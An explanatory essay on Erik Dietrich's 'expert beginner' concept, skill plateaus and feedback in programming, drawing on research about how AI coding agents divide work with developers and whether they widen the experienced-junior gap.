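# Expert beginners, stalled software skills, and whether AI tools widen the gap between experienced and junior programmers

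## Background on programming work, AI coding tools and the meaning of a gap

Programmers write and maintain the instructions that make software run. Since 2022, a growing share of them have worked with AI tools built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and can now write much of a program from a description in plain English. People in the field disagree about who benefits most from these tools. Some think beginners do, because they had the most to gain from ready-made code. Others think the tools favour people with deep expertise, who know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. If so, the tools would put the expert beginner at a disadvantage. An expert beginner is a programmer who stops improving slightly above beginner level because they believe they have reached expertise. The two sides often use the same words for different measurements,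 especially "experience" and "gap".

### From request to release

Suppose the customer-service team of an online shop asks for a way to let customers change the delivery address after ordering. The request doesn't specify how late customers can change it, who pays if the new address is abroad, or whether a late change could point to a stolen card. Someone has to settle these questions first, and that person needs to know the business at least as well as the code. The next step is design, which means deciding where the change belongs in the existing program and working out what else depends on the address. For example, the warehouse might keep its own copy of each address and print its labels at four o'clock. A design that updates only the shop's database can then pass every test the programmer thought of and still send parcels to the old address.

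From here the work follows a standard routine, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes as background to its study of successive AI tools. The team describes the task in an "issue" on a shared platform such as GitHub. A programmer takes the issue, opens a separate branch of the code and writes the change there, saving it in commits, which are sets of changes with a short description. The programmer also runs tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main version. A release packages the merged work under a version number. Maintenance lasts as long as anyone uses the feature, and includes fixing the bugs that customers find and adapting the code when the warehouse buys new software.

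Developers spend less of their week writing code than outsiders tend to assume. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of 484 Microsoft developers, coding took about 11% of working time, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two other surveys that put coding at 16%. The paper also cites a figure above 60%, but that counts debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as coding. How much time a tool could save therefore depends on the definition. If coding takes 11% of a forty-hour week, a tool that halved coding time would free roughly two hours.

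Which of these steps are routine, and which need judgement? Nearly every step has some of both. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, put the question to 171 people who use coding agents, tools that plan, edit files, run commands and test their own work from an instruction. In August and September 2026 these users said who should do each of 19 activities. Eight of the activities, matched to the steps above, came out like this:

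| Step | Activity | Mainly the person | About equal | Mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Saying what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Design | Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Writing and testing | Implementing, and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Testing | Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
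| Review | Looking for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Merging and release | Final judgement that a change is ready | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Maintenance | Deciding when and why to clean up | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Maintenance | Carrying out mechanical clean-up | 8% | 14% | 78% |

Running the tests is routine, but knowing which tests would prove anything takes judgement. Maintenance also has routine parts and parts that take judgement. In the shop, an agent can write the address form in minutes, but somebody still has to know about the four o'clock labels. Respondents who use agents are evenly split on review. The 69 who do not use agents would keep far more of the work for people, and only 21% of them would leave implementing and checking mainly to an agent. The sample is not representative of the trade, since Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn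 groups, and about half of the respondents hold senior posts.

### What each generation of tools leaves to the person

Autocomplete assistants came first. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested the next lines while the programmer typed. The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and did everything else as before, including deciding what the program should do.

Chat tools followed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers asked it to explain unfamiliar code, find errors or write snippets, which they copied into their own files. By September 2023, Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, had put chat inside the code editor, where it could use the surrounding code. Programmers still had to frame the question, fit the answer into the program and check whether it worked.

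Agents that work alongside the programmer, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, appeared early in 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer watches, approves or stops it, and remains responsible for what goes into the main version. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent that works alone. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. The developer only has to choose and describe the task, then review the result. Demirer and colleagues point out that the boundary between the two ways of working has since blurred, because the same product often does both.

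Even an agent that needs supervision can change how developers spend their day. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, one principal-level developer reported that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors, and that each round took ten to fifteen minutes. The developer still found the wait useful because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task".

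Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how people and Claude divide the work in Claude Code, the company's own product. A model read about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each and assigned every decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The percentages are approximate, since Anthropic sells the tool and a model sorted the decisions, but they match what the users in the survey said they wanted.

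Agents have spread fast. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports GitHub figures showing that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Reviewers therefore have more code to check. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Some organisations now use agents for review as well. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

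The usual measure of how capable these agents are comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Anthropic noted that by June 2026 the leading models could complete software tasks that would take a person hours. On METR's original chart, the length of task they could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

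The models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Everyday work also seems harder for the models than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Even so, agents do in one go what autocomplete did a line at a time, so a 2023 finding about "AI tools" concerns a very different product from the one programmers use now.

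### Four things that researchers call experience

Years of experience are the easiest measure to collect but a poor guide to skill. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) compared common measures of experience with how well programmers performed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, years of programming scored 0.15, years of professional programming 0.14, the number of programming languages a person knew 0.42, and people's own estimate of how they compared with their peers 0.59. The study was small, with 26 professionals, but its results fit older work. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review, concludes that beyond the first several years, differences between individuals probably matter more than differences in experience. Years of experience are somewhat useful for assessing students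 and recent starters, but little help in judging whether someone with fifteen years is better than someone with eight.

By "junior" and "senior", most people mean job level. An employer assigns it, and it roughly follows years of work, but it also determines what a person does all day. Senior developers at Microsoft do architecture, review and coordination on top of coding, so comparing how much code juniors and seniors finish partly compares two different jobs. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that people at every level used the agent for a broad mix of work. Use differed by inferred seniority, but it did not divide neatly into juniors generating code and seniors managing.

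Familiarity with a codebase, the code behind a product, is different from job title or years of experience. A senior engineer who joined last week has both but does not know about the warehouse labels. Researchers sometimes estimate familiarity from time at the company, which the Microsoft study reports separately from career stage. The estimate is rough because people change teams.

Task expertise is how well a person understands the particular problem at hand, whatever their job title. Anthropic rates it from session transcripts, based on how precisely the person gives directions, what they ask the agent to check, and who corrects whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and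 catch the case it gets wrong at month-end. Few older studies looked at anything similar. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) found 63 studies that took experience into account, only ten of which considered experience with the specific task.

The same person can count as experienced on some of the four measures and as a beginner on others. An engineer with fifteen years' work and a senior title, new to the company and to its main language, is experienced on the first two and a beginner on the other two. A junior who has spent two years on one payments system may be a beginner on the first two and experienced on the others. If one study finds that AI helps "experienced" programmers more and another finds that it helps them less, the reason may simply be that the studies measured experience differently.

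### Three gaps, and two ways to measure one

The output gap is the difference in what experienced and junior programmers produce with the tools they have. Researchers usually measure it by counting finished tasks, commits or pull requests. The unaided-skill gap is the difference in what they can do and understand without AI. To measure it, researchers have to take the tool away or question people about the code. The job gap is the difference in their hiring, pay and prospects.

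Gaps in output, knowledge and employment can change independently. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, found that those who used agents were productive but understood their code less well, and that the agents masked differences in background skill. An employer who measured only output would see the students as equal, even though their knowledge still differed. A firm might also hire fewer juniors because one senior with an agent now covers the routine work, even if the juniors it already employs are producing more than ever.

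Even a claim about the output gap alone can be ambiguous. If a senior finishes 10 tasks a week and a junior finishes 5, a tool that raises the senior's output by 20% and the junior's by 30% widens the gap from 5 tasks to 5.5, but lowers the ratio of the senior's output to the junior's from 2 to about 1.85.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, tasks a week | 10 | 12 |
| Junior, tasks a week | 5 | 6.5 |
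| Ratio, senior to junior | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| Difference in tasks | 5 | 5.5 |

The gap has narrowed as a ratio but widened as a difference. The ratio falls whenever the junior's percentage gain is larger than the senior's. The difference falls only if the junior adds more tasks than the senior does, and a junior who starts at half the senior's level needs more than twice the senior's percentage gain to do that. If the senior improves by 20%, the junior would need to improve by more than 40%.

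Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the employer's decision. Suppose the senior earns twice the junior's salary. Before the tool, both cost the employer the same per task. Afterwards, one junior salary buys 6.5 tasks from a junior or 6 from a senior, so the junior costs less per task. But a manager with only one post to fill has more reason than before to choose the senior, who now completes 5.5 more tasks a week than the junior, up from 5. If a study reports only percentage gains, without starting levels, readers can work out how the ratio changed but may not be able to work out the difference.

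## What an expert beginner is

The programmer Erik Dietrich introduced the term "expert beginner" in 2012 to explain why people with grand titles and large salaries sometimes "aren't very good at what they do". Dietrich developed the explanation in a series of posts on his blog, DaedTech, and the series later became an e-book. The explanation starts with bowling, in the post *How Developers Stop Learning*.

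### A bowler stuck at 160

Serious bowlers put a thumb and two fingers in the ball and learn to make it hook into the middle of the lane. Dietrich had no patience for that, and instead ignored the holes, twisted an elbow and flung the ball. Within a few months in an after-work league, Dietrich's average rose to about 160 out of a possible 300, then stopped improving. A former manager in the same league, who averaged between 170 and 200, explained that Dietrich couldn't get any better with that method. Improving would mean buying a different ball, learning the proper grip and accepting much worse scores for a good while before getting back to 160. After some resistance Dietrich bought the ball, but changed jobs almost immediately and hardly bowled again, so it is unknown whether the new grip would have helped.

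If Dietrich had been the best bowler in the alley, or the only one, the fast start would have looked like talent, and the levelling off would have looked like the top of the game, since nobody nearby scored higher. Those conclusions would be understandable, but the bowler goes wrong by then reasoning that experts do things correctly, so whatever this expert does must be correct. In the sequel, DaedTech's *How Software Groups Rot*, Dietrich describes such a person as stuck on a local maximum and "convinced that the local is global". A local maximum is like a hilltop from which every step leads down, even if there is a higher hill across the valley. Reaching the higher hill means going down first, which for the bowler means the worse scores that the manager predicted.

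### The branch before competence

Dietrich fits this story to a well-known model of learning by the brothers Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher. In their 1980 report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, they argued that learners come to depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience.

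The model now has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates them with a driver. The novice follows rules that ignore the circumstances, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. An advanced beginner has learned from experience how a racing engine sounds, and changes up on hearing it. With more experience, the driver notices too many things to attend to them all, and becomes competent by choosing which ones matter. On a curved freeway exit, for example, a competent driver pays attention to speed rather than gears. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert eases off the accelerator without having to deliberate.

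Dietrich adds a branch to this progression. An advanced beginner can go on to competence, or can conclude that they have already arrived and become an expert beginner. Dietrich's diagram places the expert beginner below the competent performer but slightly above the advanced beginner, because the expert beginner has had more practice working at a beginner's level. The diagram shows no path from there to competence, because moving on would require the person to see how much they have left to learn. The bowler, for example, throws the same ball every week and becomes very consistent at scoring 160, which fits the old saying about repeating the same year of experience ten times instead of gaining ten years of experience.

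Only advanced beginners make this mistake, because novices fail too often to feel like experts, and competent people, according to Dietrich, see enough of the whole field to know what they don't know. Advanced beginners have rising scores but don't see enough of the field, and they tend to assume that "if I don't understand it, it must be easy".

Dreyfus's description of competence supports this, though Dietrich doesn't use it. Competence begins with overload. Performance becomes "nerve-wracking and exhausting", and the learner may wonder how anybody ever masters the skill, so they are unlikely to think they have finished learning. Before that stage, learners can blame the rules when their work goes wrong. At the online shop, an advanced beginner who stored the delivery address the way a tutorial suggested can blame the tutorial when parcels go astray. A competent programmer who chose where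 to store it knows the mistake was their own.

Dreyfus does expect people to get stuck, but one stage later, at competence. Patricia Benner, who studied student nurses, found that those who held back from emotional involvement in their work stagnated, and Dreyfus concludes that anyone who seeks the safety of rules "will not get beyond competence". Someone stuck there may be bored or burnt out. By Dietrich's reasoning, they would not be an expert beginner, because they know too much to think they have finished learning.

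### Slow feedback and early titles

A bowler learns within minutes whether a throw was good. Programmers can run tests in seconds, but Dietrich means the slower feedback that comes from changing, testing and maintaining a design long after the first decisions. Few programmers complete that cycle in less than six months, so a developer might get ten attempts in five years. The early period of easy improvement, which lasted a few months when Dietrich was learning to bowl, can therefore last for years in programming.

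Suppose the shop's first programmer tests each change by placing one order by hand, and each change works that afternoon. The problem appears two years later, when the warehouse replaces its software and nobody can tell which parts of the ordering code still work. By then the programmer may have left for another firm or been promoted.

During those years the developer is promoted without having learned the lesson, from Software Engineer I and II to Senior, and perhaps to Lead, Architect or Principal, while recruiters use words like "rock star". In the DaedTech sequel, Dietrich adds that firms hold release parties for software that is late, over budget and full of bugs, and then promote the people who built it. One reader, who felt at risk of becoming an expert beginner, thought employers made things worse by pressing newcomers to take charge, and wanted employers to make clear that it is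 all right to be unsure.

Dietrich thinks contact with other programmers, through peer review or the wider developer community, can still dispel the illusion. Someone who gets neither has nothing to weigh against the title. The extreme case is the "tech guy" at a small non-technical firm, who was good with computers and started programming because somebody had to. The only people there to judge the work are the tech guy and colleagues who can say, at most, that it seems to work.

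### What expert beginners do to a team

In the sequel, the alley hires entry-level bowlers for the 160 bowler to train. When they ask what the holes in the ball are for, they are told that nobody there uses them. A few practise the proper grip elsewhere and start to outscore their teacher, but they leave after he calls their scores a fluke. Those who remain learn that authority comes to people who wait their turn and that mediocre bowling is acceptable at the alley. When the alley hires again, candidates with better technique seem like a poor fit, though nobody means any harm. In software, the equivalent of the bad grip might be copied-and-pasted code or a lack of automated tests.

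DaedTech's *How Stagnation is Justified* collects the arguments that expert beginners use to defend such habits. One is that the team needs no tests because its developers inspect their code after writing it. Another is that outside experts are usually right but don't understand the company's particular industry (Dietrich's example is a programmer at a bait shop). Expert beginners also tell newcomers who ask awkward questions that they will understand after working there for a while. Several of Dietrich's remedies are meant to counter these arguments. He recommends that teams settle disputes with objective measures, bring in outside auditors and never accept years of service as a reason to prefer somebody's view.

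Dietrich took part of this story from Bruce Webster, a consultant on troubled software projects. In *The Wetware Crisis*, Webster (2008) described a "Dead Sea effect" in large organisations. Water leaves the Dead Sea only by evaporation, and the salt stays behind. Similarly, the most talented engineers are the most likely to leave an IT department, because they put up with less and have more offers. The least talented stay, and make themselves hard to dismiss by becoming the maintainers of a critical system. It then becomes harder to recruit good engineers from elsewhere.

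The Dead Sea effect concerns who leaves a department, not who stops learning, so a department can suffer from it without employing any expert beginners. Dietrich thinks that departures help start the rot, which then causes more departures. Webster said that the effect isn't universal and that not everyone who stays is incompetent. During his five years at Pages Software, for example, only one person left voluntarily.

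Neither writer offered data, but later research supports one part of the argument. Fortune (2023) reports a study in the *Academy of Management Journal* which found that when high performers leave a company, other top employees become more likely to quit. That fits the idea of evaporation, though a company can lose its best people quickly without the rest having stopped learning.

### Three conditions and four hard cases

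Dietrich's posts imply three conditions for being an expert beginner: the person's skill has stalled slightly above beginner level, they have stopped trying to improve because they believe they are already an expert, and no feedback corrects that belief. Dietrich never gives a checklist, and told one reader that the expert beginner was more a composite of observed behaviour than "a measuring stick for an individual".

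Expert beginners may still get feedback. The teacher at the alley could see the pupils' higher scores but had enough authority to dismiss them, and feedback doesn't correct someone who can dismiss it without consequence. Dietrich also writes that expert beginners hold some authority or influence. Authority makes them more harmful and harder to correct, but a programmer without it can hold the same false belief, so authority makes more sense as an aggravating factor than as a fourth condition.

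| Case | Stalled near beginner level? | False belief in own expertise? | Expert beginner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent developer content to stay put | No, stalled higher up | No | No |
| Specialist in an old technology | Not in that technology | Only if they extend it to other fields | Usually not |
| Modest developer who has stalled | Yes | No | No |
| Overconfident developer who is still improving | No | Yes | Not yet |

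Contented developers are the hardest to exclude from the definition because Dietrich is inconsistent about them. The series ends with DaedTech's *Wasted Talent*, which defines the condition as "a voluntary cessation of meaningful improvement" and laments people who settle for a tasteful house and a trip to Europe. That definition might include any competent programmer who likes to go home at five. But the original essay requires a false belief in one's own expertise, and Dietrich told a reader whose boss took shortcuts that a focus on the bottom line is often self-aware and pragmatic. By that standard, a developer who could list what they don't know and has decided not to learn it is not an expert beginner.

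*The Five Dreyfus Model Stages*, from Pragmatic Thinking and Learning, points out that the Dreyfus model applies to one skill at a time. A programmer who has kept a bank's COBOL running for thirty years may be a real expert in COBOL and a novice at phone apps. Dietrich doesn't object to people disliking a technology or never having used it. The problem arises if the COBOL expert declares that phone apps involve nothing worth learning, without having tried building one.

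One reader of the original essay held a senior post, kept getting similar assignments and feared having become an expert beginner. Somebody with that worry doesn't hold the expert beginner's false belief, even if their code looks much the same. The remedy also differs, because this reader wanted harder work and time to learn, while an expert beginner would first need persuading that there is anything left to learn.

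The overconfident developer has an inflated self-image but still changes their habits when reviewers object, so they could take either path at Dietrich's branch. Inflated self-images are common. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 42% of engineers placed their work in the top 5% among their peers. If the engineers were a typical sample, at least 37% of them were wrong, and presumably many of those kept learning anyway.

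Colleagues will struggle to tell experts from expert beginners. Dietrich concedes that the two behave much alike, but thinks their arguments distinguish them. Under the DaedTech post on those arguments, a reader objected that citing "best practices" as one's only reason sounds like just what an expert beginner would do, and Dietrich agreed that it could be. Anyone who disagrees with a senior colleague can therefore call them an expert beginner, and the colleague's defence will seem to confirm it.

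### Anecdotes and stages

Dietrich's evidence is a bowling average, some invented dialogue and years of working with programmers, but research supports the idea that programmers can spend a career without gaining much skill. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) compared developers with more and fewer years of experience on ten programming tasks. Overall, the less experienced developers were as productive as the more experienced ones and introduced as many defects. The more experienced developers were faster only among those who used Java or C++, and they did not introduce fewer defects in any of the five language groups.

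How programmers spend their years seems to matter more than how many they have. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, time spent purely on programming had almost no correlation with professionals' performance (0.06), while code review had a correlation of 0.47. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) cites several earlier studies in which excellent professionals had broader but not necessarily longer experience than others. These findings fit the saying about repeating the same year ten times.

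These studies don't show that stalled programmers mistake themselves for experts, because none of them looked for such programmers. The nearest evidence suggests the opposite. Most of the small sample in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy* probably had a fair idea of their own level, judging by their self-ratings. Expert beginners may be real, and memorable to work under, but still uncommon.

Psychologists have also criticized the Dreyfus model of skill stages, on which Dietrich based the idea. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy call the stages "poorly documented" and say most of the support for them is anecdotal. They note that people can be expert in one part of a field and less fluent in another. They also think the model neglects analysis. The Dreyfus brothers had described a chess master, Julio Kaplan, who more than held his own in games played at five seconds a move while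 adding numbers read aloud to him. Gobet and Chassy reply that the brothers gave too few details to judge this trial, and that in controlled experiments with larger samples, a distracting task made players choose substantially worse moves.

The dispute resumed in 2018, when Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called the criticism a straw man because the Dreyfus brothers had written at length about how experts deliberate when unsure. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, quoted them as saying that this deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and accused them of contradicting themselves.

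How a grandmaster thinks matters little to Dietrich's argument, because his expert beginners branch off from the model at an early stage. The doubts about stages matter more. Even the model's creators have changed them. The 1980 report had two stages before proficiency, expertise and mastery, where there are now three, and Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) write that learning "usually" goes through five stages, with mastery as a sixth. If no sharp line separates advanced beginners from competent people, Dietrich can't claim that only advanced beginners fool themselves in this way, just that they do it more easily. The three conditions still work, since they require a low level of skill rather than a particular stage, but they have to apply to each skill separately. For example, a good database programmer may be an expert beginner at testing.

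### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

Dietrich puts advanced beginners on the unskilled end of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. When the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people's logical reasoning, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. They argued that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, so unskilled people can't see their own mistakes. Dietrich says much the same of expert beginners.

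Arithmetic alone can produce a pattern like this. Suppose nobody knows how they did and everybody guesses the 65th percentile. Someone at the 12th percentile then guesses 53 points too high and someone at the 90th guesses 25 points too low, although neither has more insight than the other. The limits of the scale add to the effect, as Magnus and Peresetsky show. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 can't guess much too high, and one who deserves 3 can't guess much too low. They studied 665 students at a Moscow college who predicted their marks in a statistics exam. A model containing only random error and the limits of the scale fitted the predictions almost perfectly.

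McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the psychological explanation more directly. They had 151 people solve 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then solve 90 more and rate their confidence in each answer. Measuring skill on separate puzzles kept lucky and unlucky scores from creating much of the pattern by themselves. Poor performers' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, but no worse than their weaker grasp of the puzzles would predict. Poor performers were also less confident than good ones.

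The University of Bath describes another study, in *Psychological Review*, that traces the effect to flawed statistics. But the dispute continues. *Unskilled and unaware* found that, among low performers, those who misjudged their scores more were more confident in their judgement.

Dietrich's account doesn't need the Dunning-Kruger effect. The lone bowler goes wrong because there is no one to compare with, and would do so even with ordinary powers of self-assessment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly argues that confidence can diverge from performance, especially where independent feedback is weak, whether or not Dunning and Kruger's explanation holds. Puzzles and exams also lack the promotions and flattering titles of a career. Without the effect, though, Dietrich loses a reason to expect low skill to produce false confidence by itself. The account then has to rely more on the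 workplace as an explanation, which implies that a stalled programmer surrounded by good reviewers should usually know they have stalled.

### People who got out

Some of the first readers of Dietrich's diagram had stopped being expert beginners, although the diagram shows no way to do so. Tony Hunt wrote of having been one for years before discovering "a much larger world" through close friends and Twitter. Rob Myers spent 13 years as the "Unix/C Development Guru" and credits the change to pair programming, in which two people write code together. In *Article* (2023), the programmer Jesse Warden recalls having been an expert beginner at coding, testing and object-oriented programming, a common way of organising code. After five years, Warden stopped hating the code he wrote and thought he was "done". Sixteen years later, he was thankful to hate it again.

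In the comments on DaedTech, Dietrich agreed that people can stop being expert beginners and said that the diagram had made human nature look too clear-cut. He still thought that more people stop learning for good than get out as Hunt did. Comments under a blog post can't show how common either case is, because readers may not recognize themselves in the post until they are no longer stuck. Hunt and Myers, at least, were expert beginners for a long time but got out through other people's influence.

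## Why programmers' skills level off

Most working people seem to reach what psychologists call a plateau, a long period in which they keep practicing but their performance does not improve. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson (2006) wrote in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* that most professionals reach a stable, average level and stay at that "pedestrian level" for the rest of their careers.

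Ericsson thought that people usually stop improving because of how they practise. An older explanation, which he traced to Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869), is that people improve until they reach a limit set by their inherited capacities. If Galton was right, a stalled programmer has little to gain from trying harder.

### From effort to habit

Ericsson starts from a standard account of how people learn everyday skills. Beginners concentrate on understanding the task and avoiding gross mistakes. With experience, they rarely make noticeable mistakes and no longer have to concentrate as hard. Eventually the skill becomes automatic. People often reach an acceptable level in typing, tennis or driving in under 50 hours.

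Early gains are large partly because beginners repeat the same mistakes so often. Suppose a new programmer at the online shop keeps forgetting that a customer can leave the address blank. The program crashes several times a day until the programmer learns to check for it. The programmer may also not know what happens when two people change one order at once. That might cause trouble once a year, so learning to prevent it takes longer and brings much less visible improvement.

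Once an action is automatic, it is harder to correct because people lose conscious control over how they do it. Ericsson's example is the difficulty of describing how you tie your shoelaces. More repetition then strengthens the habit without changing it, and Ericsson calls the result "arrested development". A programmer might have typed the same few lines a thousand times to log an error and let the program continue. Continuing is a bad idea when the error is a failed payment, but the programmer no longer notices making a choice. However, typing and tying shoelaces are physical skills, and programming tasks vary more. Automatic behaviour probably explains fixed coding habits better than it explains poor judgement about design.

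According to Ericsson, experts keep improving through deliberate practice, which targets a specific weakness, includes feedback and is set at the edge of their present ability. His best-known evidence comes from violinists at a music academy in Berlin. Every group spent more than 50 hours a week on music, but the best violinists spent more of that time practising alone on goals their teachers had set. By the age of 20, the best had practised for over 10,000 hours, about 2,500 hours more than one less accomplished group and 5,000 more than another. Among chess players, hours of solitary study were likewise the best predictor of skill, and the number of tournament games added very little to the prediction once researchers accounted for study.

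These are correlations, and the violinists estimated their past hours from memory. Talented players may also practise more because it goes well. But the chess result is evidence against expecting to improve just by doing the job, since a programmer's ordinary work is closer to playing games than to studying them. Deliberate practice for a programmer might mean picking a known weakness, such as handling simultaneous changes to an order, working through exercises that are slightly too hard, and having a colleague criticise each attempt. Ericsson's later overview, *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, also lists time for solving problems and evaluating the result. Few employers pay for much of this. They want the address form finished, and the programmer will usually finish it soonest by using what they already know.

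### Why a better method can look worse

Some methods stop bringing improvement however well a person practises them, as Dietrich found with his bowling grip. The shop's programmer, who tests every change by placing an order by hand, can get quicker but can still place only so many orders in an afternoon. Automated tests would allow more checks, but writing them is slow at first.

Imagine a scale that scores each month's work. Testing by hand, the programmer has levelled off at 160. With automated tests, the programmer would start at 120 and close about 10% of the remaining distance to 200 each month. In continuous form, the score after *t* months is

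S(t) = 200 − 80e^(−0.1t)

where 80 is the starting distance from 200. The new method catches up with the old one when the distance has halved to 40. That happens when e^(−0.1t) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9 months. The last column below adds up how far the programmer is behind or ahead in total, compared with having stayed at 160.

| Months since switching | Score with new method | Score with old method | Running total against staying |
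|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 160 | 0 |
| 3 | 141 | 160 | −87 |
| 7 | 160 | 160 | −123 |
| 12 | 176 | 160 | −79 |
| 16 | 184 | 160 | +2 |
| 24 | 193 | 160 | +233 |

The programmer passes the old score after seven months but needs sixteen to make up the lost work. Someone who gives up after three months has already lost about 70% of that work and gained nothing. Over the first year the programmer averages 153, so a manager comparing yearly totals would conclude that automated tests had slowed the work down, even though the programmer is now working at 176.

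In practice, a programmer who sees their results fall from 160 to 120 doesn't know how fast they will improve or how high the new method's ceiling is. If they learned at half the speed, they would need 14 months to catch up and 32 to recover the lost work. If the new method's ceiling were 165 instead of 200, catching up would take 22 months and recovering the lost work about seven and a half years, so staying with the old method would be sensible. It would also be sensible in the original example for someone who is about to change jobs and wants the best results before leaving. A programmer on a plateau has therefore not necessarily misjudged anything, whereas expert beginners believe that results above 160 are impossible.

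Programmers also can't tell from the slowdown how good their method is. With automated tests, the programmer gains 7.6 points in the first month, 2.5 in the twelfth and 0.8 in the twenty-fourth. Someone approaching a ceiling of 160 would see their gains shrink in much the same way. To find out that their ceiling is low, a programmer would need to see someone else do better with another method.

### Feedback that comes late or teaches the wrong lesson

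Programmers rely on intuition when they sense that a design will cause trouble or guess where a bug is. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how such intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuitions were remarkably good. When the two compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person learned from similar situations. Fire commanders, for example, usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and changed it only if they saw a problem.

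Intuition of this kind develops only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses. Investors have no comparable cues to a share's future price, so decades of experience won't make their hunches about it trustworthy.

Programming is fairly regular, since the same mistake tends to cause the same failure. But feedback comes much faster on some tasks than on others. A missing bracket produces an error message within seconds, while the problems caused by a bad design may appear only after years, as Dietrich pointed out. A programmer can therefore have excellent intuitions about why a test is failing and poor ones about whether a design will last. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.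 Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Poor intuitions can feel as convincing as good ones. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. A programmer who is usually right about failing tests may feel equally sure about a database design, with much less reason.

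Feedback can also be quick and wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. Something similar could happen in software if a lead developer believes the ordering code is too delicate for juniors and keeps them away from it. When a junior finally has to change it in an emergency, they break it because they don't understand it, and the lead feels vindicated.

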